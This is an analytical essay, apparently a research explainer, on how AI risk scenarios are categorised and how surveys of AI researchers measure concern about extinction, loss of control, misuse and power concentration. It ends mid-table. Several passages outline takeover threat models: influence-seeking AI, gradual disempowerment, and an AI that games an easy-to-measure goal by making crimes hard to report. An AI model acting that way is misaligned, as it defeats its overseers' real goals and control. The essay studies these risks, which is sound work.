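The reply is more convincing about action than about estimates. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, including:

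- the share of economic output that comes from AI, separate from labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make
- the proportion of widely consumed content that people create
- the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

Researchers could start collecting some of these figures without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, but they would still not know what levels should prompt a warning. Kasirzadeh leaves critical thresholds to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list them as an open research question.

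An analyst could try to estimate the risk by breaking a threat model into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose she gives Bales's first step a probability of 80%, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 5% if both are true. The result is 2%. If she raises only the last figure to 20%, the result becomes 8%. The last figure also has the least evidence behind it, since no society has been through an AI polycrisis.

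Some people instead give a single probability for a combined threat model. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Critch presents the number as a personal belief, and the quoted passage gives no calculation that others could check.

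In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology. They also respond to what they expect AI to do, so resistance could begin long before the worst harms arrive.

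The criticism is partly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation, and explain why both might fail. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, which any forecast would need. Jedlička expects that conflict over the approach of advanced AI could itself be highly disruptive, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the world safe.

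### The case for keeping categories apart

Separate categories are useful because different causes call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh wants a common framework for AI risks but still recommends different measures for her two types. For decisive risks, she suggests central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings.

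In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues similarly argue for separating risks to democracy from loss of control. They describe seven ways AI could weaken institutions and ask whether better *alignment* (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) would help with each.

Better alignment often wouldn't remove these dangers. A government agency that invites public comments could receive a million polite, well-argued submissions written with AI. None of them breaks a rule, so a better-behaved model would not solve the problem, and the agency would need another way to find out what the public thinks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that some alignment methods themselves cause harm. Training a model to satisfy its users, for example, can lead it to reinforce what they already believe. If a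 funder put all these dangers under "loss of control" and paid only for alignment research, some would remain and others might grow.

Remedies for different threats can also conflict. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Sharing advanced systems could give more people the means to carry out a cyberattack. Central control over AI development would reduce that danger but could leave the strongest systems with the few people best placed to stage a coup.

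Separating the categories helps an analyst find a remedy for each cause, but she also needs to know how they are linked to see what else a remedy might do. For gradual loss of control, Chin recommends making sure that people's economic needs are met. State payments would be one way to do that, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments could leave citizens with less power over their government.

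## The 2020 survey that divided existential catastrophe among five scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance which routes to an AI catastrophe they found most likely, and wrote definitions meant to stop the routes from overlapping. They invited 135 people, and 75 replied. Unlike later surveys of AI researchers in general, the survey went only to people who already worked on these risks. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, summarizes the results. The answers show what specialists thought six years ago, but the definitions are still worth studying because they specify which label to use when two apply.

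Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it. Their answers show how they divided the risk among the scenarios, but not how large they thought it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that drew on the unpublished full paper, reports that respondents' estimates of the overall risk had a median of about 10% and ranged from 0.1% to 100%. If the respondents at those two extremes each gave misuse a 10% share, one would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 10. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a research group's list of such studies, notes that the survey aimed to find the most likely scenarios, not to estimate the probability of the risks.

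### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues chose the scenarios that people had discussed most:

- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- *Influence-seeking AI*: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
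- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- *War*: a war between humans, made worse by AI, causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- *Misuse*: one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI.

The superintelligence scenario comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though the researchers who ran the survey later thought the label was probably a mistake, since the book describes many other scenarios. The next two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten illustrates easy-to-measure goals with a robot police officer that is told to reduce the crime rate and does so by making crimes hard to report.

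Three of the five scenarios are forms of loss of control, although the one about easy-to-measure goals fits that label loosely. None is called power concentration or democratic erosion. In Astral Codex Ten's description, misuse includes a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. A respondent who feared a coup and one who feared an engineered plague would therefore both have raised the figure for misuse, and nobody could tell from that figure which threat each had in mind.

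### The exclusion clauses

Two of the descriptions excluded cases that another scenario covered. The easy-to-measure goals scenario left out any catastrophe in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. The misuse scenario left out catastrophes caused by misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI; these counted as war.

The clause on easy-to-measure goals limits that scenario to catastrophes that the other scenarios don't cover. Suppose a respondent expects companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI systems that pursue simple targets, and expects influence-seeking systems to then exploit this arrangement and take over. She has to give the scenario a probability of zero, even though she thinks the simple targets matter in every such catastrophe.

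The war and misuse scenarios can overlap, because the misuse clause excludes only wars that AI brought about. Two countries might fight a border war that would have happened without AI, and one of them might release an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone. This fits the description of war, because the war became an existential catastrophe only through AI, but it also fits misuse, because AI didn't bring about the war. The clauses also don't specify how to classify a human coup that turns into an AI takeover.

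Replying on LessWrong to a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), co-author Schuett said the team was aware of several limitations, especially the mutual exclusivity of the scenarios. They had tested the questions on about ten people, and more than once a tester asked them to undo a change that the previous tester had suggested. Testers disagreed on several points, including whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive.

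### What the rule does to 100 imagined catastrophes

An invented example shows how much the clause about war matters. Of 100 existential catastrophes, 40 involve only misaligned AI (AI systems with goals their developers did not intend), 20 involve only misuse, 20 involve only war, and 20 involve both misuse and war. In one of the last 20, a government fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, so it strikes first with a weapon that AI helped design.

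| What happens to the 20 mixed cases | Misalignment | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They count as war (the survey's rule) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| They count as misuse (the reverse rule) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| They count as both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The catastrophes are the same in every row. A funder who saw only the first row might spend twice as much on preventing war as on preventing misuse, while one who saw only the second might do the opposite. The last row adds up to more than 100, so it can't be read as a division of the total, but it is the only row that shows how many of the catastrophes involve misuse at all. The published results give no figure for the mixed cases, so readers can't convert the survey's numbers from one row to another.

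### Similar medians and divided respondents

The median share for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Those six figures add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, which looks like a mistake but isn't. The median is the middle answer for one scenario, and the person who gave it is often a different person each time. Three invented respondents are enough to show it:

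| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Each person's answers add up to 100, but the medians add up to 40. The medians also make it look as if everyone considers A and B equally unlikely, even though Anna is fairly sure of A and Ben is fairly sure of B.

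The same effect explains why the medians for the three misaligned-AI scenarios add up to 37.5% at most, even though Clarke and colleagues got a median of 50% when they first added up each respondent's shares for the three. In the invented table, the respondents' totals for A and B are 80, 80 and 20, so the median total is 80, but the separate medians for A and B add up to only 20.

Respondents disagreed a good deal. For every scenario, at least one person gave it 70% or more. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points depending on the scenario. For superintelligence, a quarter of respondents said 5% or less and another quarter said 20% or more. Clarke and colleagues point out that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. An even split over six options is only about 17%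 each, so anybody with mild preferences will put something below 10%.

When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke found only weak correlations, so respondents didn't divide into obvious camps. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey hadn't asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule also means slightly different groups may have answered for each scenario, and people who have spent hours on a scenario may take it more seriously than people who haven't.

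According to Astral Codex Ten, respondents in government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to misaligned AI, with differences on the order of 10% versus 15%. Inviting more policy researchers would therefore have changed the survey's averages.

Most respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

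### Whether the list produced the similar averages

The mean shares for the named scenarios ranged from 15% to 18%, close to the 17% or so that each would get from an even split over six options. This might be a coincidence, but psychologists have found that people drift towards an even split over whatever options they see. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes five studies of this effect and suggests that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated some related experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the original findings, though with weaker effects.

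This bias could have affected the survey's main figure for misaligned AI. Three of the six options involved misaligned AI, so an even split would give it 50%, the same as the median total the survey found. If the list had one option for misaligned AI and three for misuse (say cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance), the same specialists might well have given misaligned AI a smaller share.

At least one respondent gave a scenario 70%, so not everyone split the points evenly. The bias could still have pulled strong opinions part of the way towards an even split. Measuring that effect would have required sending a random half of the respondents a second version of the survey, with the same scenarios grouped differently.

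Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to think something else would happen first, without finding the superintelligence scenario any less plausible. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years, and when people divide a fixed total, they can only give a share to a new scenario by reducing the share of an old one.

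### Too much AI and too little

The survey counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A LessWrong reader noticed that this definition includes some catastrophes in which AI plays no part. For example, a nuclear war that destroys civilisation in 2050 would count as due to AI if building a safe and highly capable AI system would have prevented it.

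Another commenter called this a bad conflation, because one question now covered both the danger of using too much AI and the danger of using too little. The two dangers call for opposite remedies, such as stopping AI research or funding more of it. One of the survey's authors replied that combining the cases was reasonable, since different decisions about AI would avert the catastrophe in both, but admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. He added that the survey was meant to cover what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

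The reply is a stronger defense of the definition than of the results. At least one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. Schuett guessed that most people never thought of them and that the effect on the results was small, though he said it was hard to tell. Respondents who did include them had no obvious scenario to assign them to. The war scenario applied only if no catastrophe would have happened without developments in AI, so the nuclear war of 2050 would have had to go under "other".

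The researchers also advised readers to treat the survey's findings cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many, and said they would do many things differently if they ran it again. They came to think that some of their concepts were too vague for precise probabilities, so two people could interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. They also wished they had asked more open questions.

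Readers have still tried to use the numbers to set priorities. In 2023, a commenter matched each scenario to a field of work and calculated that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hardest version of AI alignment. Clarke replied that respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that fields don't correspond to scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for instance, could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The commenter answered that the overlap between the misaligned-AI scenarios and the other two didn't seem very large. He may be right, but the survey didn't collect the data needed to check.

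### What a large "other" share means

"Other" had the highest median (20%) and mean (25%) of the six options. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest were less explored than the five on the list.

A high figure for "other" can combine several unlisted scenarios that are each less likely than the named ones. Five at 4% each, for example, would add up to 20%. Some of the share also belonged to variations on the three misaligned-AI scenarios, which appeared in a few of the written descriptions. The respondents who wrote these presumably thought the survey's versions were too specific to fit.

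The 20% figure may also be too low. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. Students who saw six kinds of fault gave "all other problems" about 8%. A second group, whose list omitted three of the six, including ignition faults, should have given "other" about 47% to cover them. They gave it only twice the first group's share and assigned most of the missing share to the faults still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better. If AI specialists behave like the mechanics, they will also have underestimated whatever the survey's list left out.

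These effects work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either for this survey, so the 20% can't be used to estimate how much danger the five scenarios miss. It does show that the best-known scenarios of the day could leave out a good part of what worried specialists.

A survey without an "other" option would hide this. If respondents had been forced to divide the 25 points proportionally among the five named scenarios, the mean shares would have risen from between 15% and 18% to between 20% and 24%, making each scenario look a third more likely without any new evidence. They would also have had to count the polycrisis that Bales describes under whichever scenario came closest. Including "other" avoids these problems, but a funder can't do much with a percentage for unnamed dangers, so the written descriptions are at least as useful as the number.

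## Two surveys of AI researchers with opposite headlines

Two large surveys of AI researchers appeared in 2026. In one, about half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These findings can both be right, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else.

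AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, produced the 10% finding, and a team at University College London (UCL) produced the 3% finding. Both groups recruited people who had published AI research of any kind, not just specialists in its risks.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly changed over the first three rounds, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023). The third round, in October 2023, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the survey phrased the question.

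The most general version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrowed the question, reports that 1,321 people had answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

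In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace explains that everyone who finished the survey was asked two of four questions about outcomes like extinction. Three of the four asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, one of them only within the next 100 years. The fourth asked about the value of the future as a whole, including the chance of "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

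Even so, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

In the survey, respondents also rated how much concern each of eleven harmful scenarios, plus "other", deserved over the next 30 years. One scenario, quoted in TIME's profile *Katja Grace*, was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". At least a third of respondents considered each scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern, according to AI Impacts. The news site DailyAI reports that the figure was 86% for deepfakes and over 70% each for the manipulation of public opinion and engineered weapons.

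AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, describes the survey in some detail. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

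The median answer to the general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three direct versions combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

AI Impacts also repeated the scenario ratings. For each of the seven scenarios that Portfolio covers, the table shows the share of respondents who rated it a substantial or extreme concern, along with the closest of the five labels.

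| Scenario | Share, December 2024 | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% | Democratic erosion |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% | Democratic erosion |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% | Misuse |
| Authoritarian regimes control their populations with AI | 69–72% | Power concentration, democratic erosion |
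| AI increases inequality | 69–72% | Power concentration, loosely |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% | Loss of control |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% | None: this gives only a severity |

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% probably makes the change in opinion look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay the same for years and then jump. If 52 people out of 100 say 5% and 48 say 10%, the median is 5%. If four of them move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points. In the actual survey, the mean rose by about two points.

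The 51% figure appears in both rounds but measures different things. In 2023 it was the highest share for any one version of the question, while in 2024 it was the share for three versions combined. Comparing the two would suggest that nothing had changed, but the medians and means changed.

### What the extinction question covers

The general question covers both extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but loses all influence over its future, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A permanent world dictatorship is harder to classify. It would disempower nearly everyone, but the dictator is human, so a respondent could argue that the species as a whole had kept its power. Definitions of existential risk also differ on which of these outcomes count, so the result doesn't mean that half of researchers see a 10% chance of everybody dying.

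The general question also doesn't specify a mechanism. Respondents who fear a rogue AI system, an engineered plague or an automated war all answer the same question with a single number. This avoids the trouble that Clarke and colleagues had with overlapping scenarios, but the answer doesn't help a funder choose between work on alignment and work on vaccines.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 round and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also complains that the scenarios leave open what the AI could do and when, and thinks such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems.

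Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She thinks the different concerns together are a reason to be careful. This is a good defence of asking the question, but it leaves van Erven's complaint about the mechanism largely unanswered, because people can agree on 10% without agreeing on what could go wrong.

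It is less clear that the missing mechanism made the answers more alarming. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a list of reasons a car might not start gave too little weight to faults the list left out. If AI researchers behave similarly, a question that named a plague, a war and a rogue AI system might have produced higher estimates than one that named no mechanism.

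Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The general extinction question doesn't require that assumption and refers only to future advances in AI. Dietterich's other objection applies to it more directly. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and they aren't asked to justify their figures.

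Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that her colleagues hold a wider range of beliefs than people think, and that she has written about the arguments against expecting extinction. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions closely, which anyone can do, but their wording matters more than who paid for the survey.

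### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid forecasts. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain or varied their views are. This criticism is fair if applied only to the extinction question, but it overlooks the survey's scenario ratings, which let respondents express other concerns.

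O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and they analyzed 4,260 responses.

The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received answers from 3,718 respondents. One team member sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 provisional codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and applied them to all the answers by hand. The table lists seven of the codes.

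| Code | Share of answers | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
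| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

"Misuse" has an unusual meaning here, since it covers careless or unsuitable use, while deliberate harm has its own code.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks, and that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come from how people deploy it. The answers are evidence against any claim that AI researchers in general are very worried about extinction, but weaker evidence about what researchers think AI will become. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a contested term that the survey left undefined, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

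The UCL respondents were about as optimistic about AI overall as the AI Impacts respondents, with 87% saying that its benefits outweigh or at least match its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask how likely respondents thought an existential catastrophe was, so readers can't tell from the 3% figure whether the other 97% put the chance at zero, 1% or 30%.

### How 51 codes divide a worry

The shares for the published codes add up to about 137% because the team could give each answer up to three codes and gave about 1.4 on average. An answer such as "a few companies will build an AI that nobody can control" could count under both power concentration and alignment.

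Even so, having many codes makes each one look small. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment are closely related, and many people would group them as fears about losing control of AI. Their combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. It is 8.4% if no answer received more than one of these codes, and 4.0% if every answer under the two smaller codes also received the alignment code.

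O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for those codes add up to 26.8%, so the overlap was only about two percentage points. If the codes about losing control overlapped just as rarely, their combined share would be close to 8%. They may overlap more, since an answer like "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which the team gives as an example of existential risk, could also count as a worry about control.

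Existential risk ranks sixteenth in the list, at 3.4%. A combined category for losing control could rank as high as fourth, just behind misinformation. For consistency, other related codes should then be merged too. Power concentration (3.9%), the behaviour of big technology companies (2.1%) and the pursuit of profit (3.2%) could together reach 9.2%. People who worry about companies with too much power may be as numerous as people who worry about losing control of AI, but the published ranking splits each group across several codes.

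The codes are also not very distinct. The team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which reads more like malicious use. Its example of malicious use mentions armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, although the code's description refers to criminals and members of the public. No code clearly covers governments using AI to control their citizens, which around 70% of AI Impacts' respondents rated as a serious concern. The closest is probably manipulation, at 1.9%, which the team describes as AI used to influence or control people.

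None of this is enough to raise 3% to 51%. Merging codes can roughly double or triple a share, but the largest defensible figure for fears about losing control is still far below half.

### A top worry and a probability

A hypothetical researcher who works on image generation puts the chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 10%. She is almost certain that fabricated videos will disrupt elections within a few years, and she thinks about such videos most days, partly because her research makes them easier to produce. AI Impacts would count her among the 51%. In the UCL survey, she would write about fake videos, and the team would code her answer as misinformation.

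Her answers don't conflict, because she can judge how likely an outcome is without comparing it to her other worries. Choosing a top worry does require that comparison, and several things besides probability can affect it, such as how soon the harm will come and whether she feels responsible for it. Portfolio makes much the same point about the two surveys: people can take an extreme risk seriously while other problems dominate their everyday concerns.

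If the two surveys describe roughly the same population, then out of every 100 researchers, 51 would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, while at most 8 would name any of the three related worries. At least 43 would therefore see a sizeable chance of catastrophe but name something else.

A sceptic could object that this is too many. Losing humanity's whole future would be enormously worse than a few disrupted elections, so a 10% chance of it should outweigh a near certainty of fake videos. The sceptic would expect anyone who really believed the 10% to name that risk. On this view, the UCL answers show that the probabilities are guesses people make because they are asked for a number, which fits Dietterich's doubts about how carefully they answer.

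The objection depends on people worrying about a risk in proportion to its probability multiplied by its severity, and they often don't. Many smokers accept the figures on lung cancer but worry more about their rent. Still, the sceptic is probably right that some of the 10% answers are not firmly believed, and neither survey can show how many.

AI Impacts' own data contain the same mismatch. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. The extinction questions and the ratings went to the same pool of researchers, so a difference in samples can't explain why catastrophe looks more prominent in one set of answers than in the other. The different time frames may be part of the reason, since the ratings covered only 30 years and the general extinction question had no time limit.

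A much smaller and more recent survey shows a similar pattern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents still thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society. The percentages are rough because the sample is small.

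Policymakers can't infer researchers' policy views directly from either kind of answer, so they have to ask whether researchers support a slowdown. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% said the same of slower development, even though half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% in favour of more work on AI safety.

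### Separating question, format, sample and date

The surveys differ in what they asked, how people could answer, who replied and when. Nobody has run an experiment that varies one of these at a time, but the published results are enough to rule out some explanations.

The surveys' dates explain very little of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, between AI Impacts' rounds of October 2023 and December 2024. At least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more in the earlier round, and 51% did in the later one. For timing to explain the gap, concern would have to have fallen sharply by that summer and then recovered. Both surveys are about two years old, so they are better evidence of how answers depend on the question than of what researchers think today.

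Differences between the samples matter more, though they can't explain most of the gap. The AI Impacts respondents had published in a handful of leading venues, while UCL's list included social scientists who study AI and researchers from other fields who apply it. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes its own sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

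In the UCL survey, 5% of respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. This gives a rough idea of how much the mix of respondents could have changed the result. Even if every respondent had considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, the figure would, on these numbers, have been 5%.

The people who did not respond are a bigger unknown. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 round, suspected that researchers with little interest in AI risk had never opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people and those who want to be heard, and that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence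 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the separate possibility that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were. If only 20% of non-respondents to the 2024 survey would have given a 10% chance or more, then with one in ten responding, the share for everyone AI Impacts contacted would fall from 51% to about 23%. This would undermine the headline but still be far above 3%.

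Probability estimates can vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% from AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard version also asked people to choose a range instead of entering a number, added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded", and came more than two years later, so the whole gap can't be attributed to who was surveyed.

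The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% varied by 13 percentage points among AI Impacts' four versions of the question. The effect was far larger for forecasts about automation. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

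The remaining explanation is the response format, which probably accounts for most of the gap. The table orders the relevant results from the most restrictive format to the least.

| What respondents did | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote down one worry, coded as existential risk | UCL | 3.4% |
| Wrote down one worry, with at least one of the three related codes | UCL | 4.0–8.4% |
| Rated "AI causes a catastrophe" as a substantial or extreme concern | AI Impacts, 2024 | 43% |
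| Rated "a powerful AI has badly set goals" as a substantial or extreme concern | AI Impacts, 2024 | 46% |
| Gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10% | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% |

The big increase comes in the middle of the table, between two rows that both report answers about worry or concern. The UCL respondents had to think of one thing themselves, while the AI Impacts respondents could rate everything on a list. Asking about probability instead of concern, in the last row, adds only a few more points.

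That last step is small partly because the threshold is 10%. With a threshold of 25%, the final row would show 26%, well below the ratings of concern. Differences between the surveys' samples also affect the comparison. But the step from a few per cent to more than 40% is so large that it would still appear with most thresholds.

The UCL survey contains cleaner evidence that question format matters, because its respondents also ticked negative effects of AI on a list. Their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When the same people had to write down one worry, privacy received 4.0%, the sourcing of training data 1.1%, security 1.2% and fraud 0.9%. Some worries about cybercrime were probably counted under malicious use. Even so, very few people can name a danger as their one worry even when many tick it on a list. A later study of 24 risks used a format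 between these two, letting people choose their top three from a list.

The topic of an interview can also make a category more prominent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The most common concerns were power concentration and rapid progress behind closed doors. In the UCL survey, power concentration had received 3.9%. The interviews came a year later and included people from the leading companies, but they were also about using AI to automate AI research, which naturally raises the question of who would control the results. They therefore can't show that researchers in general had become more worried about power since 2024.

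## The MIT study of 24 risk categories

AI Impacts and UCL surveyed AI researchers of every kind. A study published in June 2026 instead asked specialists in AI risk to rate each of 24 risk categories separately. The categories came from the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

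### From 1,725 risks to 24 categories

To build the database described in *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Their searches returned 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that estimates when further reading is unlikely to turn up anything relevant, and kept 43. They later added 31 more that experts had recommended. From these 74 documents they copied out 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording where they could.

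Wording was a large part of the problem. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance. To make the entries comparable, Slattery and colleagues sorted them in two ways. A *causal* taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. A *domain* taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of hazard or harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Experts later rated these subdomains.

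Slattery and colleagues based their domains on a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. They tried to fit the collected risks into its six areas, changed the areas where something didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. The risks that most often didn't fit were safety failures in AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or poor governance. The new taxonomy kept the 2022 division between misinformation and malicious use, so false content falls into different domains depending on whether anybody meant to deceive.

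The five labels used so far match the 24 categories unevenly:

| Label | Closest of the 24 categories |
|---|---|
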